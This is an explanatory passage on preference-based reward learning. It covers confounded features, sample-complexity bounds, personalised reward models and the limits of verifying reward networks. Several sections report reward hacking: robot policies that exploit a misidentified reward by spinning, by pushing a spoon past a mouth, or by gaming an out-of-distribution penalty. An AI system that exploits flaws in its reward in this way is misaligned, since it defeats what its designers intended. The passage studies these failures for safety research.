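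Irrelevant features can also fit a person's answers by chance, and this becomes more likely as k grows. Suppose a person answers ten comparisons, and the feature list includes 1,000 irrelevant features, each equally likely to be higher in either trajectory. A given feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with all ten answers. It has the same chance of disagreeing with all ten, in which case a negative weight fits perfectly. On average, about two of the 1,000 features fit every answer. After 20 comparisons, the expected number is 0.002. More data of the same kind removes these coincidences, but it doesn't separate shade from grey, which match because of how the training floors are lit.

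### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated trajectories by mixing random actions into a well-trained policy, and used each task's true reward to decide which of two trajectories was better. They fitted a reward to 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a new policy on it. The reward was a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, but the same ambiguity applies.

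The network's inputs included everything the true reward depends on and many irrelevant numbers. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 inputs were irrelevant: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joints' speeds and the target's coordinates. In Feeding, 21 of 40 were irrelevant, including the spoon's orientation and the position of the person's head. In Itch Scratching, 23 of 42 were irrelevant.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
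|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed even though they had been trained well enough to score highly on the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, high joint speeds went with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned to reward speed a little. Spinning made the arm so fast that this small reward outweighed everything else. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in.

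The other two tasks show that irrelevant features are only part of the problem. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed difference in position, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. That difference is a relevant input, so removing the irrelevant ones didn't help. In Itch Scratching, removing irrelevant inputs wasn't enough, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had made a scratching motion greatly improved performance.

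More data greatly improved the success rate only in Feeding, where going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised it from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent. The same increase raised it from 4 to 10 per cent in Reacher and from 0 to 1.3 per cent in Itch Scratching.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Held-out comparisons come from the same process as the training data. If they all come from floors where grey cells are shaded, every set of weights in the first table scores 100 per cent. If 2 per cent come from afternoon floors, the weights (−1, 0, −4) still score at least 98 per cent. Policy training, however, searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward rather than sampling from that process, so an error that affects only rare situations can determine what the robot does.

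Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent. On the training data, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states the robot visited when it optimised the learned reward, the larger network was further from the true reward (0.707 against 0.598). In experiments with noisy labels, some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards learned from less data with 98.5 per cent accuracy.

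They also tried two fixes. The first penalised the robot for leaving the region covered by the training data, but the robot learned to exploit the penalty, and performance got worse. The second collected new comparisons from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, but performance was still poor even though accuracy stayed high.

### Sparse weights and Bayesian priors

A sparse prior assumes that most weights are zero, which can greatly reduce the feedback needed if it is true. Suppose only three of 64 features matter. There are 41,664 possible sets of three, so finding the right one takes about 15 yes/no answers, and learning the direction of its weights takes at least another 7. The minimum was 209 answers when all 64 features could matter.

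Sparsity can't separate grey from shade, though. A common method penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. For grey and shade, this sum is 4 for every split between (−4, 0) and (0, −4), so the penalty favours none of them. Penalising squared weights selects (−2, −2), which fails in the afternoon. Tien and colleagues already used a squared penalty on their networks' weights. Minimising the number of nonzero weights keeps either grey or shade, but gives no reason to choose grey. The choice can even depend on the units. If the designer records shade as 2 instead of 1, a shade weight of −2 has the same effect as a grey weight of −4, so the absolute-value penalty selects shade.

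A Bayesian prior can separate the two features if it treats them differently. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance v₁ for the grey weight g and v₂ for the shade weight s. The most probable split minimises g²/v₁ + s²/v₂ while keeping g + s = −4, which divides the −4 in proportion to the variances. The robot takes the right afternoon route if v₁ is more than three times v₂. If v₁ is nine times v₂, for example, then g = −3.6 and s = −0.4. But the split comes entirely from the prior, so a designer who wrongly expects shade to matter more gets a robot that avoids shade, and no data from the training floors will correct it.

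### Selecting features from instructions

People can often state what matters more easily than they can demonstrate it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and asks which of the 19 numbers describing a scene are relevant. During training, it adds random noise to each number labelled irrelevant and penalises any resulting change in the reward. In simulation, a method that used the instruction without these relevance labels needed 4.7 times as much data on average to do as well, and deleting the irrelevant numbers instead of adding noise to them required up to 33 per cent more.

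Deletion did worse because the language model makes mistakes. With clear instructions it kept every relevant number, but 21 per cent of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", it dropped 9 per cent of the relevant numbers, and 47 per cent of those it kept were irrelevant. When it first used a demonstration to work out what the person meant, only 30 per cent of the numbers it kept were irrelevant, but it dropped more of the relevant ones, 12 per cent. Dropping a relevant number can do far more harm than keeping an irrelevant one. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent.

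Hwang and colleagues also tested masking on a physical robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided the arm according to assigned preferences. The language model's masks reduced the average loss by 44.8 per cent compared with no mask, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4 per cent. The demonstrations contained real human error, but experts following assigned preferences may be easier to learn from than ordinary users.

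*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken-style corrections to edit the feature list. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes a feature for a bowl. An earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 (optimal) when one was missing, 0.95 when the only fault was an irrelevant feature, and 0.59 when the list needed both an addition and a removal. The full method consistently earned higher rewards than the methods it was compared with, in an evaluation that included a study with people's own corrections and demonstrations on a real robot. The method relies on the language model to distinguish features that people don't care about from those they merely didn't mention.

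### Reasons and explanations

A person can also give a reason for each choice. If the robot's owner says "because it avoids grey cells", the learner can assign the whole −4 to grey. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) turns each reason into a direction in a space of learned features. The method splits each trajectory's features into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice. The stricter of its two versions requires the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward.

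In one of their tasks, a robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red in training. A standard reward model predicted 98 per cent of preferences correctly with the training colours and 54 per cent with the colours swapped. Training on a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised accuracy with the swapped colours to 60 per cent, and adding reasons raised it to 82 per cent. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, it was still 78 per cent. The experimenters generated all the reasons automatically and ran every test in simulation. Real people may give vague reasons, or name one reason when they had several.

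The robot can also explain its reward and let a person object. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, describe a car trained on data in which drivers always stop for pedestrians with dogs and a dog never appears alone. The car could have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for either, or for any object. If it reports how much each feature contributes to its reward, a person can see that it gives too little weight to dogs without foreseeing the case of a dog alone.

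For a linear reward, one of the explanations Mahmud and colleagues use is the weight vector itself, so a single correct explanation from the person identifies the reward. But Abbeel and Ng treated the weights as unknown because they didn't think they could write them down for driving. Mahmud and colleagues therefore also let the person choose the better of two explanations, which assumes that people can recognise sound reasoning. Their method outperformed learning from ranked trajectories alone in five small test domains, but they report no user study.

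### Comparisons that separate the features

The most direct remedy is to create situations in which the correlated features vary separately. If the owner compares the two afternoon routes and prefers the long one, the learner knows that t is less than 1. Comparing a sunlit white cell with a shaded white one is even more informative, because the owner has no preference between them, and a tie gives an equation while a preference gives only an inequality. The shade weight must therefore be zero and the grey weight −4. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties for this purpose and selects them by how much they affect a model's reliance on spurious features.

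To tell two features apart, someone has to be able to produce a case in which they differ. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, reduce confusion by choosing comparisons the model is uncertain about, and by inferring that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But no choice of comparisons can separate two features that coincide in every available trajectory. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) instead lets a person change the scene. When a laptop always stood in the same place, none of the models could learn from corrections to the robot's movements that the laptop mattered rather than its location. After the person moved the laptop, one model learned the right feature, but others still failed, including the earlier feature-trace method of Bobu and colleagues.

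Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, combine a prior with comparisons that the robot chooses. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then sorts its features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the person demonstrated consistently, discards what it learned about relevant features the person neglected, and holds the weights near zero for features a language model labels irrelevant. It then asks the person to make the comparison it expects to be most informative, which will usually concern a neglected feature, and tells them which features to focus on.

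In simulations with four distracting objects on a table, this prior improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over standard question selection when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other. This is good evidence that people can give useful answers to targeted questions, but the method depends on the features being grouped correctly. When the robot tells the person what to focus on, the method assumes that the answer depends only on the neglected features. If the language model has wrongly marked a feature as irrelevant, these answers cannot correct that feature's weight.

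## Does the analysis carry over to learned features and language models?

The analysis applies to the last layer of a typical reward model for language models, but not to the network below it, which computes the features. To train a language model on human feedback, developers often first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred response higher. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

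Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, describe the usual design. The reward model is itself a language model with a new last layer. Its last hidden layer turns a prompt x and a response y into k numbers, φ(x, y), and a single linear layer turns these into a score:

R(x, y) = w·φ(x, y).

The score is therefore linear in k learned features. Google's Gemma-2B has 2,048 of them, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. In robotics, Merker and colleagues also keep the linear form but allow features that a network has learned or that a language model has proposed from a description of the task.

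### What survives and what doesn't

If we treat a whole response as one action, there are no later steps to add up, so φ(x, y) takes the place of the feature counts. A person who prefers y to y′ has weights that satisfy

w·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) > 0,

which is a half-space, so several comparisons together still give a cone.

Reward models usually allow for inconsistent answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of y minus the reward of y′. This is 73 per cent when d is 1 and 95 per cent when d is 3. An answer therefore makes the weights on one side of the boundary less likely instead of ruling them out. The length of w also matters, because doubling the weights raises 73 per cent to 88. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of d, so the answers don't constrain its weight, but this does no harm when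 the reward is only used to choose between responses to the same prompt.

The earlier results also relied on fixed features that the person and the agent share. Training the network further can change learned features, and then every row of the constraint matrix Δ changes too.

Learned features also have no agreed meaning. Suppose one reward model has features for a response's helpfulness h and length l, with weights (3, 1). A second model has the features h + l and h − l, with weights (2, 1). Both compute 3h + l, so they agree on every response. If the better response in a pair is one unit more helpful and two units shorter, the row in the first model's features is (1, −2). The first model scores 3 − 2 = 1 and passes. A tester who applied the same row to the second model's weights would get 2 − 2 = 0 and fail it, although the two models are equivalent.

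The tester can avoid this by running both responses through the network under test and taking the difference between the features it computes for them. For the second model, the row becomes (−1, 3) and the score is −2 + 3 = 1. But the tester now needs pairs of real texts that a person has ranked. The tester can no longer compute Δ from the person's weights, because nobody knows what weights the person has on the network's features, or whether any weights on them fit the person's preferences.

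### Learning the last layer from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the features are fixed and that the person's reward is linear in them. They acknowledge that this is a simplification of practice. For example, the developers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, could also train the features while learning the reward.

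The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error after n comparisons is at most a constant times

√((k + ln(1/δ))/n).

For δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6 for three features, 67 for 64 and 4,099 for 4,096. Reaching a given error bound therefore takes about 61 times as many comparisons with 4,096 features as with 64. The minimum number of yes/no answers also grows in proportion to k.

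The constant grows quickly with the size of the rewards. When one response's reward is higher by 1, a small increase in that gap raises the probability of choosing it by about a fifth as much. When the gap is 5, the probability rises by only 1/150 as much. If the same response is nearly always chosen, we can tell that it is better but learn little about how much better.

The bound applies only to the error on the pairs people compared. This error is the root mean square difference between the true and estimated reward gaps over those pairs. It doesn't include errors in the weights along directions that the comparisons leave unconstrained.

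The bound on the loss from acting on the learned reward therefore includes a second factor, which is larger when the comparisons cover the features of the best responses less well. Suppose compared responses typically differ by 1 in politeness and by 0.1 in accuracy, and the two vary independently. The factor is 1 if the best responses stand out by 1 in politeness, but 10 if they stand out by 1 in accuracy, in which case the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

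Even with a large dataset, the estimated reward can be badly wrong if one response is rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 reward on average, however many comparisons there are. Suppose one response's reward is 1 lower than its rival's, and people compare it only once. It wins that comparison 27 per cent of the time, and when it does, maximum likelihood estimation gives it a very high reward. More comparisons between the other responses don't correct the mistake.

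A pessimistic learner avoids this by considering all the weights that fit the data reasonably well and judging each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. With good coverage, its loss shrinks in proportion to √(k/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They see the common penalty for moving a language model far from its original behaviour as a form of pessimism. But such a penalty has to track coverage well, or the model may learn to exploit it, as the robots did in experiments by Tien and colleagues.

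Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, make similar assumptions but allow the people who use the model to have different preferences from those who supplied the data. They improve the bound on the squared error of the learned parameters from order √(k/n) to order k/n, which still grows with k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a squared error of 0.01 with 4,096 features takes about 41 million comparisons under the old bound and about 410,000 under the new one.

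In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) gets a much faster rate by asking only whether the learned reward identifies the best response. The number of comparisons needed then grows with ln(1/ε), where ε is the allowed loss, so dividing ε by ten adds a fixed number of comparisons instead of multiplying the total. The rate doesn't contain k, but its constants depend on the set of candidate rewards.

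The result assumes that under every reward in this set, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This is a strong condition for linear rewards, and it removes the hardest cases for learning and verification. Responses tie at the boundaries between the regions where each is best, so the learner has to rule out in advance all weights near these boundaries. On the robot's floor, the learner would have to know beforehand that the owner's weights aren't close to the direction (−1, −2), where the short and long routes tie.

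### The alignment dimension

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which sets of rewards can be learned at all, without assuming that rewards are linear. In their model, each response is either acceptable or unacceptable. For every prompt, a reference model produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ. The learner sees training prompts with N responses each, labelled as acceptable or not, and then must pick an acceptable response from N candidates for a new prompt.

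Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a set of rewards using pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A pattern makes exactly one response in each pair acceptable, so three pairs have eight possible patterns. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that can be chosen so that the set contains a reward for each pattern, or infinity if there is no largest number. They prove that a set of rewards is learnable in their sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

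Their method learns to compare two responses and then holds a tournament among the candidates. Suppose at least one candidate is acceptable, B are unacceptable, and the method correctly judges every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate then wins at least B comparisons, while an unacceptable one can beat only the B − 1 other unacceptable ones. The overall winner is therefore acceptable, regardless of the results within each group. If γ is 0.2 and the learner may fail 5 per cent of the time, 19 candidates are enough. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of training prompts needed is proportional to the alignment dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

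A set of rewards can be too varied to learn and still have an alignment dimension of zero. Suppose each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always acceptable, and the second may or may not be, with no pattern across prompts. A learner can't infer from any finite dataset whether the second response is acceptable for a new prompt. But as with the aligned reward set, it can behave well without identifying the reward. It picks the first response whenever that is among the candidates. Otherwise the second is the only candidate, and with enough samples it is very likely to be acceptable.

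Pessimism can fail in this setting. In one example, a pessimistic learner rejects both candidates because the data don't show which one is acceptable. Hanneke and colleagues cover only rewards of 0 or 1 and leave real-valued rewards for future work. They give no alignment dimension for linear rewards, so their theorem doesn't yet connect learnability to k.

### How many dimensions do people's preferences need?

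A reward model with one weight vector represents everyone by the same average preferences. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, always giving the majority's answer leaves 49 per cent dissatisfied. They propose that everyone share the same features but have their own weights. The network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so a new person needs to supply only enough comparisons to fit a short weight vector.

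They trained such a model, based on a version of Gemma 2B, on about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and responses. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible raters. The model had to learn useful features from the comparisons alone, and they tested it on 500 raters that weren't in the training data.

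With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the raters became more varied. Thirty-two features worked well even though only 13 properties determined every choice, and a designer who knew this would have set k to 13. Learned features may match those properties only roughly, in which case the model needs more than 13 features.

The model predicted about 70 per cent of a new rater's choices after ten comparisons. In the most varied population, each property is equally likely to be liked or disliked, so every comparison divides the raters evenly and no single reward can predict more than 50 per cent of choices on average. Identifying one of that population's 8,192 equally likely raters takes at least 13 yes/no answers, so perfect prediction after ten comparisons was impossible there, whatever the features.

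Barreto and colleagues also tried refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new rater, which did no better than leaving the model unchanged. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how raters differ. But Gemma-2B's last hidden layer has 2,048 features, and ten answers can't determine 2,048 weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether refitting failed because of the features or because there were too many weights to fit.

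In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the number of weights matters. They start with 4,096 frozen features from an existing reward model that doesn't distinguish between people. They learn a matrix that reduces these features to a small set of basis rewards, and model each person's reward as a weighted average of the basis rewards. They learn the matrix from one group of people and fit only the averaging weights for new people. The table compares this method with a single reward fitted to the same 4,096 features, with both tested on the new people.

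| People | Comparisons per new person | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, nearly uniform | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summary raters, 100 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summary raters, 150 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, users from many countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

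The results for simulated people are the least informative. Bose and colleagues generated each person's reward as a weighted average of ten existing reward models, so ten dimensions were enough by construction.

Results for real people are more useful, but personal taste may not explain the whole gain. On the Reddit data, LoRe's advantage fell from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points when each training rater supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, which suggests that LoRe gained partly by using scarce data better. In PRISM, 643 training users supplied about 2,500 comparisons in total, fewer than the 4,096 weights in the single reward. Neither method had enough PRISM data to determine its parameters, and we can't tell how much of the ten-point gap reflects differences between people.

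A small basis also limits whose preferences the model can represent. The averaging weights can't be negative, so the model needs one basis reward that favors long answers and another that favors short ones to represent people with either preference. If someone cares about a quality that no mixture of the basis rewards captures, more comparisons from that person won't help.

Luo and colleagues look for the important dimensions without knowing who made each choice. For each of 550,000 pairs of responses, they subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and treat each direction as a weight vector. The next table gives the accuracy of a conventionally trained last layer and of the best of the first 100 components.

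| Test | Gemma, trained layer | Gemma, best component | Llama, trained layer | Llama, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the first component alone did about as well as the trained layer, so one dimension can give a good average score while missing a lot. On user-friendliness, Gemma's trained layer scored close to chance, and a different component did much better. Most of the components that did well were among the first 40.

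These figures overstate the components' accuracy, because Luo and colleagues used the test data to pick the best of 100. With 80 test pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64 per cent. The results for humour and user-friendliness are well above this, but small gains such as the one for scientific rigour could be due to selection.

Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for using principal components, but their derivation has a sign error. They shift the feature differences so that their average is zero and then argue that the best weights satisfy

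Σw = (2λ/c)w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences and λ > 0 is the strength of a penalty on long weight vectors. This would make w a principal component. But c is the slope at zero of 1 − σ, where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, and that slope is −1/4. Since 2λ/c is then negative and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, only w = 0 solves the equation. Shifting the average to zero removes the typical difference between preferred and rejected responses, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn from. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

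Learning good shared features also takes enough different people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and true error. If the number of raters stays fixed, the bound doesn't go to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater. The Reddit experiment used 20 training raters, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

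### The cost of verifying a network

With fixed features and a fixed list of comparisons, the sign check and the linear programs both take polynomial time, so verification stays fast even when k is 4,096. Verification becomes much harder if the tester wants a guarantee about every possible input, for example that no harmful response can score above some threshold.

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are on and off, the network is linear and a linear program can check it. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

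The problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. To see why, we can turn a logic puzzle into a reward. The inputs x₁, …, xₙ lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. For this clause, let S = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, and define S in the same way for the others. The reward is

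R = −Σ ReLU(1 − S) − Σ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)),

where the first sum runs over clauses and the second over inputs.

The first sum is zero only if S is at least 1 for every clause. Each term of the second sum equals xᵢ up to one half and 1 − xᵢ above it, so it is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore never positive, and it reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether a ReLU network's reward reaches a given threshold would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are a standard NP-complete problem. In the other direction, a linear program can quickly check any proposed on/off pattern.

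This reward is linear in its features, which are the inputs and the outputs of the ReLUs, and every weight is 1 or −1. The hard part is working out which feature vectors the inputs can produce, and knowing the weights doesn't help with that.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. Language models add another difficulty because the number of possible texts is so large. Bose and colleagues give typical vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and inputs of 2,048 tokens or more. Even with the smallest vocabulary and the shortest input length, there are about 10^9,226 different inputs.

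### Does checking the last layer verify the whole model?

A model that passes a test of its last layer ranks the tested pairs correctly. Extending this to new pairs requires the assumption that the person's reward is linear in the model's own features. Under that assumption, if the feature difference of a new pair is a sum of tested rows, each multiplied by a non-negative number, the person and the model must agree on the new pair because they agree on all the tested rows.

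This covers few new pairs when k is large. With 4,096 features, a thousand comparisons leave at least 3,096 directions unconstrained. Coverage could be much better if real texts vary in far fewer dimensions. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. But a language model trained to maximise the reward may produce unusual texts that lie off this surface.

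The assumption can also fail. If the network gives the same features to an accurate answer and a subtly false one, no last layer can score them differently, just as no weights could help the robot without a moisture sensor. Looking at the weights won't reveal this, so the tester has to find a pair of texts that differ in what the features leave out.

The layers below can also change without affecting the test. Two networks could compute identical features for ordinary texts but different ones for texts that contain a certain rare phrase. If they have the same last layer, both pass any test that doesn't include the phrase, but they may rank texts that contain it in opposite orders. A last-layer check verifies only that layer's weights, while the reward on untested texts also depends on the rest of the network.

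Some language models have no reward layer to check. Direct preference optimisation, a method that Sahu and Wells describe, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before this training. A tester can still compute this reward for any two responses and check whether the one a person chose has the higher reward, but there is no short weight vector to inspect.

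Even a correct reward model may not lead to a well-behaved language model. If the reward model is used to pick the best of several finished responses, its scores directly determine which one is returned. Barreto and colleagues did this in one experiment, with up to 40 responses to choose from. If a developer instead trains the language model on the reward, the language model may learn something other than maximising it. The tests by Brown and colleagues assume that the agent optimises its reward, and checking the reward model's last layer provides no evidence for that assumption.
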